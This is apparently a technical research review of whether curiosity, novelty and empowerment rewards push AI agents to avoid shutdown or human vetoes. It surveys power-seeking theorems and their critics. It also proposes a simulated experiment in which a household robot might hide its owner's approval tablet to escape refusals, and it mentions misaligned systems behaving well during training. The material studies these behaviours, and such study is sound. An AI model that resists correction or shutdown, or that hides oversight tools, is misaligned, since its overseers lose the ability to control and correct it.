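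"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" distinguishes episodic returns, which stop at "game over", from non-episodic returns, which carry on into the next game. It gives the example of Alice, a player attempting a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room. With episodic returns, a failed jump reduces her future reward to zero, which may make her too cautious. With non-episodic returns, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. In the paper's experiment on the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on novelty rewards found more rooms with non-episodic returns, and one run found 21.

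Burda and colleagues kept episodic returns for points scored in the game. Otherwise, they explain, an agent could collect an early reward, deliberately get a "game over" and repeat this forever. The same could happen with an intrinsic reward. In the formula for death without the signal, the loss becomes a gain when $V(s_0)$ exceeds $V(s')$. An agent that avoids endings only when they are boring should seek out an ending that leads somewhere new.

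Some designs reset what counts as new at the start of each game. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), for example, rewards an agent for visiting new squares on a grid laid over the screen, and clears the record of visited squares between games. If such an agent's return included rewards from later games, it would gain by dying once it had run out of new squares. That is this reference's inference, not a reported result.

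The formula also applies to a veto if $s_0$ stands for the situation in which the robot chooses another goal. If the owner refuses the kettle, the robot loses the difference in reward between the kettle and its substitute, as calculated earlier. If the owner brings out an unfamiliar kitchen gadget after each refusal, the robot may gain from being refused. Game deaths resemble vetoes only in that the same formula applies to both. Nobody decides on a game death, and the agent needs the skills that prevent it to explore the game anyway. Influencing an approval process would take different skills, which may be useless for exploration.

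Curious agents don't reliably avoid danger either. The distillation bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* often spiked when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they tended to jump back and forth over a moving skull or walk between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach. The same agents rarely saved keys for the level's last two doors, which would have meant giving up easier rewards earlier. Hiding a tablet now to get more approvals later requires a similar sacrifice.

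### When novelty seekers die more often

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reports the main contrary finding. It argues that standard test games are unusually stable, so an agent must act skilfully to see anything new. In *Tetris*, by contrast, blocks keep falling whatever the player does. Novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on. In a *Doom* task where enemies throw fireballs, their performance also worsened over time. A simulated humanoid placed at the edge of a cliff learned to jump off, because this gave it a greater variety of falls.

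Berseth and colleagues trained other agents on the opposite reward,

$$r(s_t) = \log p(s_t),$$

where $p(s_t)$ is the probability that a model fitted to the current episode gives to the new state. This reward is high when the state is familiar. These agents learned to play *Tetris* without dying, to dodge fireballs and to brace themselves at the edge of the cliff. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports the distinction between stable and unstable worlds with an agent that can switch between the two rewards. It settled on seeking surprise in a maze and on avoiding it in *Tetris*.

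Novelty rewards therefore seem to lead an agent to preserve itself only where it must survive to reach new states. Similarly, a novelty-seeking robot would be under pressure to resist its owner's vetoes only if they kept it from something new. A surprise-minimising robot could be under more pressure, since an owner's unpredictable interruptions would surprise it.

Whether a curiosity-driven agent avoids being stopped depends largely on how its designer represents stopping. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that seek the greatest variety of future actions and states. In their world, death is a state with one available action forever, so they avoid it without any survival reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) replies that physical death breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings,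 which increases disorder, so death should attract such an agent unless its designer has built that boundary into the model.

### The theorem that curiosity kills

All these games restart after a death, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens to a thorough explorer in a world that does not restart. Their agents receive ordinary rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected return eventually approaches the best return still possible from its current situation.

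The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself.

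The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has put its hand in a fire ten times and then stops for good. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that stops at ten would miss this reward, so it could not be optimal in every environment. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, and to any sequence of actions that a program can specify, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most

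$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as an accident of exploration, which weakens the idea that curiosity in general favours self-preservation. But the result does not apply directly to the curious agents in the games, because none of them is guaranteed to explore so thoroughly. The theorem also does not cover theoretical agents that weigh expected rewards by their beliefs, since such agents may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

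The theorem covers any event, including the robot permanently disabling the tablet. We infer that a thorough enough explorer will eventually do this too, unless it loses the opportunity. The robot would then be resisting oversight without any instrumental pressure, since it would disable the tablet simply because it tries everything.

As a safer alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its next action. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it defers to the mentor less and less often. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, where an agent that fell into one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor was a program that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor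 choose about 7 per cent of its actions and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

### An experiment with a veto

None of the experiments described here combined an intrinsic reward with a human veto. Mentee comes closest to combining curiosity with an overseer, but its mentor supplies actions and never forbids a goal. Off-switch experiments in gridworlds and shutdown tests on language models concern stopping an agent, which is a different intervention from a veto.

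We propose an experiment with the household robot in simulation. The robot has ten practice goals that take 100 steps each, and a simulated owner refuses two of them, with a new selection for each run. The robot can also spend 20 steps moving the tablet out of the owner's sight, which prevents refusals, or moving an identical decoy, which has no effect. Before the experiment, it practises moving both until there is nothing left to learn. Its practice skills reset after each run, but the goal selector keeps what it has learned about the tablets. If the robot comes to move the real tablet more often than the decoy, it is probably because doing so prevents refusals.

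The researchers would then vary how far ahead the selector gets credit and how long each run lasts. If it gets credit only for its current choice, it should treat the two tablets alike. If it gets credit for the whole run, it should learn to move the real tablet in runs of 1,000 steps, because doing so lets it master nearly ten goals instead of eight. In runs of 500 steps it should leave both tablets alone, because the two vetoes would not reduce the number of goals it can master in that time.

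A third variation would change what follows a refusal. If a refusal ended the run, the robot should have a reason to move the tablet even in the short runs. If each refusal gave the robot a new object that took 100 steps to master, it could still master ten goals in a long run, so it should leave the tablet where the owner can see it. Researchers would need to repeat the test with real owners, who might notice that the tablet had moved and respond.

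## Do the power-seeking theorems cover agents that seek novelty?

None of those experiments gave a curious agent a veto to avoid, so the case that such agents benefit from fewer vetoes rests on theory. One argument is based on option value. An agent that does not yet know which of its goals will prove best does better if it can still choose among all of them once it learns, so it loses something whenever a person rules one out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) argues more broadly that AI systems that plan strategically and have problematic objectives have an incentive to seek power by default, because power is useful for pursuing objectives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) concludes that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones. This conclusion is based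 on theorems about reward-maximising agents, but the theorems assume a kind of reward that differs from novelty.

### What an open choice is worth

Suppose an agent at a hub can step into any of ten goal states. Once it enters one, it stays there and collects the same reward at every step. The ten rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns them before it chooses. The best of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the agent can expect 10/11, or 0.909, per step. If its owner vetoes two goals at random, it can expect 8/9, or 0.889. If the owner shuts it down, it can reach only the shutdown state. In the theorems, that state's reward is drawn the same way as the others, so the agent can expect 0.5.

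Two vetoes therefore cost the agent about 0.02 per step, while shutdown costs about 0.41, or twenty times as much. In general, a veto on $b$ of $n$ goals costs

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n-b}{n-b+1} = \frac{b}{(n+1)(n-b+1)}.$$

An agent loses an average of 0.0002 from two vetoes when there are 100 goals, and 0.25 when there are three. With ten goals, the owner vetoes the best one in 20 per cent of draws, and the agent then loses about 0.1 on average. In the other 80 per cent, it loses nothing.

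Keeping options open has value only if the agent learns something before it chooses. An agent that had to pick blindly would expect a reward of 0.5 whether it had ten goals, eight or one. What the agent knows also affects whether it should give up some reward to avoid vetoes. Suppose the household robot can prevent both vetoes by hiding the tablet, which reduces its reward by 0.01 per step. If it already knows its rewards and which goals its owner will refuse, it should leave the tablet alone in at least 80 per cent of draws, because the owner allows its best goal in 80 per cent of them. If it knows neither yet, hiding the tablet gains it 0.02 on average and loses it 0.01, so its expected reward rises, even though in 80 per cent of draws it loses 0.01 and gains nothing. A curious agent usually knows little about which goals will turn out to be rewarding, so keeping options open matters more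 to it than to an agent with a settled task.

The earlier estimate of how much progress a learning-progress agent loses to vetoes assumed that all goals were equally rewarding. The same arithmetic can be used when they are not. If each of ten goals yields a random amount of progress between 0 and 1, vetoing two of them reduces the agent's expected total by 2 per cent if it has time for only one goal, 8 per cent if it has time for five, and 20 per cent if it has time for all ten.

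### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this reasoning into theorems about Markov decision processes. These are models with a set of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The theorems assume that the set is finite. If an agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, its visit distribution is

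$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The visit distribution is thus a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. If $\mathbf{r}$ lists the reward of each state, the policy's return is the product $\mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. The set of all visit distributions available from $s$, written $\mathcal{F}(s)$, represents the agent's options. At the hub it has ten members, one for each goal.

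Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best attainable return over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy for reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot influence. The fraction in front converts the total return into a per-step figure, so POWER stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At the hub, the discount factors cancel and POWER is the expected best reward, which is 10/11 before the vetoes and 8/9 after them.

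The theorems concern "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by shuffling a reward function so that the same rewards go to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffles support the claim as contradict it. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half of the shuffles, not counting ties. Turner and colleagues write this as $\ge_{\text{most}}$ and apply it to distributions of reward functions as well as to single ones. They acknowledge that this gives every shuffle equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

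Two results matter most for vetoes. The first is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, meaning that the options at $s'$ all appear among those at $s$ once some pairs of states have swapped names, then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \ge_{\text{most}} \text{POWER}(s',\gamma).$$

The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that actions $a$ and $a'$ lead from $s$ to states that the agent can reach in no other way, and that the options after $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$. Then

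$$P(s,a,\gamma) \ge_{\text{most}} P(s,a',\gamma),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the action is optimal. The proofs use a matching argument. Whenever a reward function makes $a'$ better than $a$, swapping the rewards of the matched states makes $a$ better than $a'$. Different reward functions give different swapped versions, so $a$ cannot lose more often than it wins.

Another result is that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time do not end up in any given absorbing state if others are available. Shutdown is usually an absorbing state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could.

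The theorems do not cover vetoes on goals explicitly, but we can apply the second result to such vetoes. Suppose that leaving the tablet alone leads to a hub with eight permitted goals, and hiding it leads to a hub with all ten. If hiding takes no extra steps, the ten-goal hub contains everything the eight-goal hub does, so hiding the tablet tends to be optimal. But an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward is indifferent in 80 per cent of draws of the reward function. If hiding takes extra steps, the two sets of options no longer match for an agent that discounts future reward, so the result does not apply.

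Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal in only a third of draws. They explain that POWER depends on the mean return, while the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. Hiding the tablet gives a mean gain of 0.02 but a median gain of zero.

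### Why novelty does not fit

Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems assume that each state always gives the same reward, whereas a novelty reward depends on what the agent has already seen. They do mention intrinsic motivation as something an outsider may not know about a future agent, and they cite Burda and colleagues' curious game-playing agents as agents that benefit from avoiding death.

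This changes how much reward the agent loses when the owner vetoes goals at the hub. If an agent with a count bonus has to stay in whichever goal state it enters, all ten give the same declining series of rewards, so the owner can veto nine of them without reducing the agent's reward. If the agent can instead return to the hub between visits, it does best by rotating among the goals. Two vetoes then reduce its reward from them by about 11 per cent in the long run, because the total grows with the square root of the number of states. With a fixed random reward, two vetoes reduce it by 2 per cent whether or not the agent can return, since it goes to its best state and stays there. Turner and colleagues point out that alternating between two states is never uniquely optimal under a fixed reward if the agent could stay in either, so their proofs ignore alternation, which is how a novelty seeker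 earns its reward.

A mathematician could fix this by adding visit counts to each state, so that "stove, first visit" and "stove, second visit" become different states with fixed rewards. But counts only rise, so the agent never returns to the same state, and the result about absorbing states does not apply. The number of states is also infinite unless the designer caps the counts. With a cap of 100, every state's reward eventually stays at 0.1. If that includes the shutdown state, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward is indifferent to being shut down.

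Including the visit counts also changes what the shuffles mean. Swapping the rewards for "stove, first visit" and "sink, hundredth visit" produces a function that assigns 0.1 to a new state and 1 to a very familiar one, so it no longer rewards novelty. Swapping the stove and the sink at every visit count leaves the count bonus unchanged, because it treats all states alike. A result about most shuffles therefore applies mainly to rewards that nobody has proposed using.

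Counting shuffles is useful when we don't know an agent's reward. Turner and colleagues present their results as what to expect from an arbitrary reward function when we have no prior information, and note that designers do have such information. We have the formulas for novelty and learning-progress rewards, so we can directly calculate how much reward an agent loses to a veto, as in the earlier examples.

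Trained agents also rarely find optimal policies, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An optimal policy would have crossed the pit that stopped Pathak and colleagues' Mario player. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines a version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In its example, the agent is very unlikely to discover the actions that lead to two of the five final states. With uniform rewards, the agent's power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach three states and 0.83 if it can reach all five. By this measure, a veto on a goal that the agent has not learned to reach does not yet reduce its power.

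The theorems do apply to one part of an autotelic agent, its goal-conditioned policy. In Gershman's version, shuffling the policy's reward only changes which goal gives a reward of 1, so "most reward functions" here means most goals the selector could pick. If the policy must choose between the shutdown state and ten goal states, staying on is best for ten of the eleven possible goals. This creates pressure against being switched off during an attempt. But a veto replaces the policy's goal without blocking the way to it, and the policy gets no reward from goals it is not pursuing. The veto instead reduces the selector's reward, which the theorems do not describe.

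### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Two later papers try to relax the assumption that agents are optimal and have arbitrary goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent need only be retargetable, not optimal. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four. More generally, if $n$ separate swaps each redirect the agent from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

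This covers agents that learn by trial and error which action pays best, and even agents that choose among outcomes at random. It does not cover an agent that always does the same thing, or one that explores too poorly to find the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so no change in the reward can redirect it to another. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will go for the sword instead of the key if the rewards for the two items are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a stronger explorer, to be even more retargetable, and speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable.

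This suggests a less direct way for curiosity to create pressure. Burda and colleagues' novelty bonus helped agents explore many rooms of the same game. We infer that adding such a bonus to a task reward should make an agent easier to redirect by changing the task reward, and therefore closer to the agents in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. The pressure would come from the task, and curiosity would help the agent learn the skills to respond to it. A designer could not redirect an agent trained on a count bonus alone in this way, because it has no separate task reward to change.

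Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results do not apply or are less worrying, including agents that are retargetable in their immediate actions but not in their final outcomes. A selector that scores each goal by its own recent progress seems to fit this description. Turner and Tadepalli also do not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states. A robot with a camera and uncapped visit counts would face such a world.

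*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection that an agent's goals are not random, because training shapes them. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

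Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so shuffling those rewards gives other goals that are also compatible with training. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where one action shuts it down and others lead to $n$ states that it can keep revisiting. If the discount factor is high enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is about 91 per cent for ten such states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, that each compatible goal is equally likely, that rewards are never negative and that no state from training is reachable from the new one.

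Their theorem applies to agents with less arbitrary goals, but it still assigns a fixed reward to each state, so it doesn't solve the problem with novelty. Curiosity might even weaken the result, since an agent that explores more during training leaves fewer states unvisited. The fraction $n/(n+1)$ also doesn't apply to vetoes, because it compares one action that ends everything with all the actions that don't, and a robot that isn't allowed to practise with the kettle can still go almost anywhere.

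### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems do not show what people have used them to show. He separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it, which is close to the distinction between pressure and resistance. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

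Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues, one of which he calls premise shifting. To argue that AI threatens humanity, one has to show that agents will pursue enough power to disempower people permanently. The theorems show at most that agents will avoid shutdown, which explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop but not why it would be dangerous. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. The objection has less force for vetoes, where it is enough to show that a robot would gain by hiding a tablet, not that it would take over the world.

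Another objection is that shuffled rewards are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never likely to have the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad rearrangements without making him more likely to have one. He expects intelligent agents with reasonable training to be in a similar position.

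The best reply is probably Krakovna and Kramar's model, because it identifies which values training leaves open. However, it assumes that all the compatible goals are equally likely, and Thorstad could answer that a capable learner would generalise sensibly from what it has seen. Another reply is that training may favour the dangerous values. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with misaligned goals could behave well in training because it expects people to penalise bad behaviour, and the reward it earns would reinforce those goals. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that strategic planners with problematic objectives will seek power by default, but accepts that preventing this through training may not be hard if people try.

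The designer of a novelty reward writes its formula, so there is little need to guess what the agent is rewarded for. Thorstad is right that we learn nothing about the agent from shuffled versions of that formula. But he is optimistic because agents can learn good values from training, and that reason doesn't apply to a count bonus, which has no term for the owner's wishes however long the agent trains.

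### Dreamland

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a designer could easily remove the threat. The designer could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions would favour going in. The designer could fill Dreamland with harmless activities such as counting sheep, and agents that avoid shutdown would enter it and stay there.

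Defenders of the theorems can accept this, in which case the threat has an easy solution. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply but thinks it undermines the original argument, because if adding thousands of trivial states makes no difference to the agent, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

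Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a better reply, though they do not discuss Dreamland. In part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards depend on which items the player holds, so many different screens count as the same outcome. If we count only the differences that affect an agent's reward, ten thousand rooms of sheep count as one outcome and Dreamland is no larger than shutdown. This saves the counting argument, but we have to know something about the agent's reward before counting, which is close to Thorstad's point.

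Dreamland could attract a novelty seeker, because a count bonus rewards the number of different states visited, even trivial ones. In a sealed Dreamland with 10,000 states, the robot that was confined to its kitchen could earn 10,000 over 10,000 steps instead of 1,860. An agent that maximises this reward would enter willingly, even though it would lose all its outside options, because it gains from new states and not from keeping its choices open.

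Dreamland is less attractive if the outside world is also full of new states. An agent that can find a new state at every step outside gets a reward of 1 per step in either place for the first 10,000 steps. After that, Dreamland has only repeat visits, and its total reward over 40,000 steps is about 27,800, which is 30 per cent less than the total outside. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step would be nearly indifferent between the two, since it gives almost no weight to anything 10,000 steps away.

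What Dreamland must contain depends on how the agent measures novelty. With smoothed counts, thousands of nearly identical sheep would soon give the agent very little reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error would stay for a noisy television, while one rewarded for learning progress would need a steady supply of skills it could learn.

A designer could therefore use a rich sealed environment to retire a novelty-seeking agent without creating pressure against retirement. But the same environment creates pressure against a veto on entering it. If the owner of the kitchen robot wants it to keep working and forbids it to enter Dreamland, the robot loses 81 per cent of its reward. That is the same share it lost under the rule against leaving the kitchen, and more than it would lose under most other single vetoes.

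### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

Two other philosophers start from agents with unknown goals and reach more qualified conclusions. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that rationality biases even an agent with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving those desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that disempowering people would preserve them, partly because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. On this view, showing that agents will seek power harmfully requires more specific assumptions about what they want.

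Gallow's biases can weaken or reverse when the robot has a specific reward. An owner who refuses goals unpredictably adds chance to the robot's plans. A robot with random desires could reduce that chance by hiding the tablet, but it could also do so by proposing only goals that the owner always accepts, which the owner would like. A robot rewarded for prediction error gains from unpredictable answers, so it could prefer to keep the uncertainty. The bias towards preserving desires has little bearing on vetoes, because a refusal changes what the robot practises but not the selector's reward. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

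Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions, but thinks they contain some truth. His agents move through a finite decision tree that ends in outcomes. Each agent can assign any utilities to those outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. An agent's power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position gives an agent every distribution that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

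Tarsney's framework suits curious agents better than Turner and colleagues' does, because an outcome can be the whole history of a run, including how much of it was new. Applying it to curious agents is our own step. If removing vetoes carries no penalty and leaves every existing plan available, no agent does worse without them, whether it seeks novelty, learning progress or something else. But removing two vetoes at the hub extends the agent's range only towards two goals. An agent whose fixed rewards are drawn at random gains from the removal in 20 per cent of draws and is otherwise indifferent. Tarsney assumes that agents settle ties at random, so this agent would remove the vetoes 60 per cent of the time. If removing them carried even a small penalty, that figure would fall below 20 per cent.

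Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25 per cent. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would rule it out, but an agent that likes only one would raise its probability to 25 per cent, because ruling out a different outcome would leave it at 11 per cent. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal, so Tarsney expects power-seeking to be more predictable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which a household robot does not gain by hiding a tablet.

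## Does rewarding empowerment or knowledge create more pressure than rewarding novelty?

Tarsney's agents benefit from having many reachable outcomes only because this helps them get something else. Some researchers reward the range of outcomes itself, so an agent gets more reward for having options even if it never uses them. Others reward an agent for what it knows, which is closer to learning progress. People often apply arguments about one of these two rewards to the other, although a veto affects them differently.

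### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its own sensors through the environment. For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead,

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s),$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits the reading reveals about which actions the agent took, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. In information theory this maximum is called a channel capacity. It runs over every way of choosing actions, so it depends on what the agent could do and not on what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward".

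*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. At the hub with ten goal states, that gives $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Two vetoes reduce it to $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, but only if they are enforced. With one reachable state left, it is 0.

Two vetoes therefore reduce an empowerment maximiser's reward at the hub by about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the agent with fixed random rewards. Each veto also removes more reward when fewer goals remain. Going from ten goals to nine removes 0.15 bits, and going from two to one removes a whole bit. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid it. An agent with only one permitted goal also has zero empowerment, so by this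 measure it is no better off than one that has been shut down. A learning-progress agent with only one permitted goal could still earn the full reward for mastering it.

Vetoes may also lower an empowerment maximiser's reward by blocking goals it would never pursue. If the agent can wait at the hub, waiting counts as an eleventh outcome, and its empowerment there is 3.46 bits. Its empowerment in each goal state is zero because it can't go anywhere from there, so it would wait at the hub forever. Each veto would still lower its reward by reducing the number of outcomes it could reach from the hub.

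Unpredictable refusals reduce the robot's empowerment more than predictable ones. Suppose the household robot can't choose to wait, but can propose a forbidden goal, see the refusal and stay at the hub. If the owner always refuses the same two of the ten goals, the robot can bring about nine outcomes (eight goals and a refusal), so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. If the owner instead refuses any proposal with a probability of 0.2, a refusal reveals nothing about what the robot proposed, and its empowerment falls to $0.8 \times 3.32$, or 2.66 bits. Compared with the 3.32 bits it would have without refusals, the loss is over four times as large in the second case, although a randomly chosen proposal is equally likely to be refused in both.

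### Skills the robot has and skills it lacks

When an agent loses options, a learning-progress agent loses only the reward for what it would still have learned, but an empowerment maximiser loses reward immediately. How much it loses depends on how empowerment is calculated. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. A robot that has ten goals and no idea how to reach any of them has no subjective empowerment over them, even if its arm is capable of reaching all ten.

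The table applies this to two vetoes on the robot's ten equal goals. The learning-progress figures come from the earlier practice-budget example, and the empowerment figures are this reference's own.

| Situation | Learning progress lost | Objective empowerment lost | Subjective empowerment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned, 1,000 steps left | 20% | 10% | None yet |
| Nothing learned, 500 steps left | None | 10% | None yet |
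| All ten goals mastered | None | 10% | 10% |

Rewarding a robot for learning progress creates pressure to keep access to skills it has yet to learn, while rewarding it for subjective empowerment creates pressure to keep access to skills it already has. The learning-progress reward would therefore give the robot no incentive to resist its owner removing a skill it has fully learned, but the removal would lower its empowerment reward at every later step.

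Discounting shrinks the learning-progress loss, because that loss comes at the end of training. Empowerment loss starts immediately, so the share lost stays at about 10 per cent for any discount factor.

A short planning horizon may offer little protection either, because the reward already depends on which states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. If hiding the tablet prevents both vetoes, the robot's empowerment rises by 0.32 bits as soon as the tablet is behind the bread bin, so even an agent that counts only its next reward could gain from hiding it. For this incentive to arise, the robot's model must connect the tablet with the states the robot can reach. The affected states must also lie within $n$ steps, so a five-step empowerment agent loses nothing when its owner forbids a room eight steps away.

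### What the universal AI paper proves

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment. The ideal agent is AIXI, a theoretical model by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run. It considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

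Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI for the gap between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$, the agent's mixture of candidate policies. They show that the same penalty appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an approximation that researchers use because exact empowerment is usually too hard to compute. Leaving out an average over possible histories, the formula is

$$\mathcal{E}_\phi = \mathcal{I} - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i),$$

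where $\mathcal{I}$ is the true empowerment over $k$ steps and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two policies differ. The penalty is never negative, so the approximation never exceeds the true value. Earlier work had proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under suitable conditions. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the penalty shrinks to zero and that variational empowerment therefore reaches its maximum.

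But that maximum is only the true empowerment of the agent's current situation. Suppose a robot is in a room with three reachable states, where its true empowerment is 1.58 bits and the approximation gives 1 bit. As the policies converge, the approximation rises to 1.58 bits. The formula does not make the robot move to a hub with ten reachable states, where its true empowerment would be 3.32 bits.

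Hayashi and Takahashi make that last step in prose, saying that an agent often needs states with more control to maximise its reward. This is the familiar instrumental argument, which the power-seeking theorems support only under their own assumptions. They also compare two regions with equal short-term reward and say that an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the one with more control. That is true of an agent rewarded for empowerment, but it doesn't show that AIXI is such an agent.

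The paper concludes that pursuing high-empowerment states often shows up as power-seeking, even without any immediate advantage in reward. It extends the concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. The paper reports no experiments. It assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment tractably.

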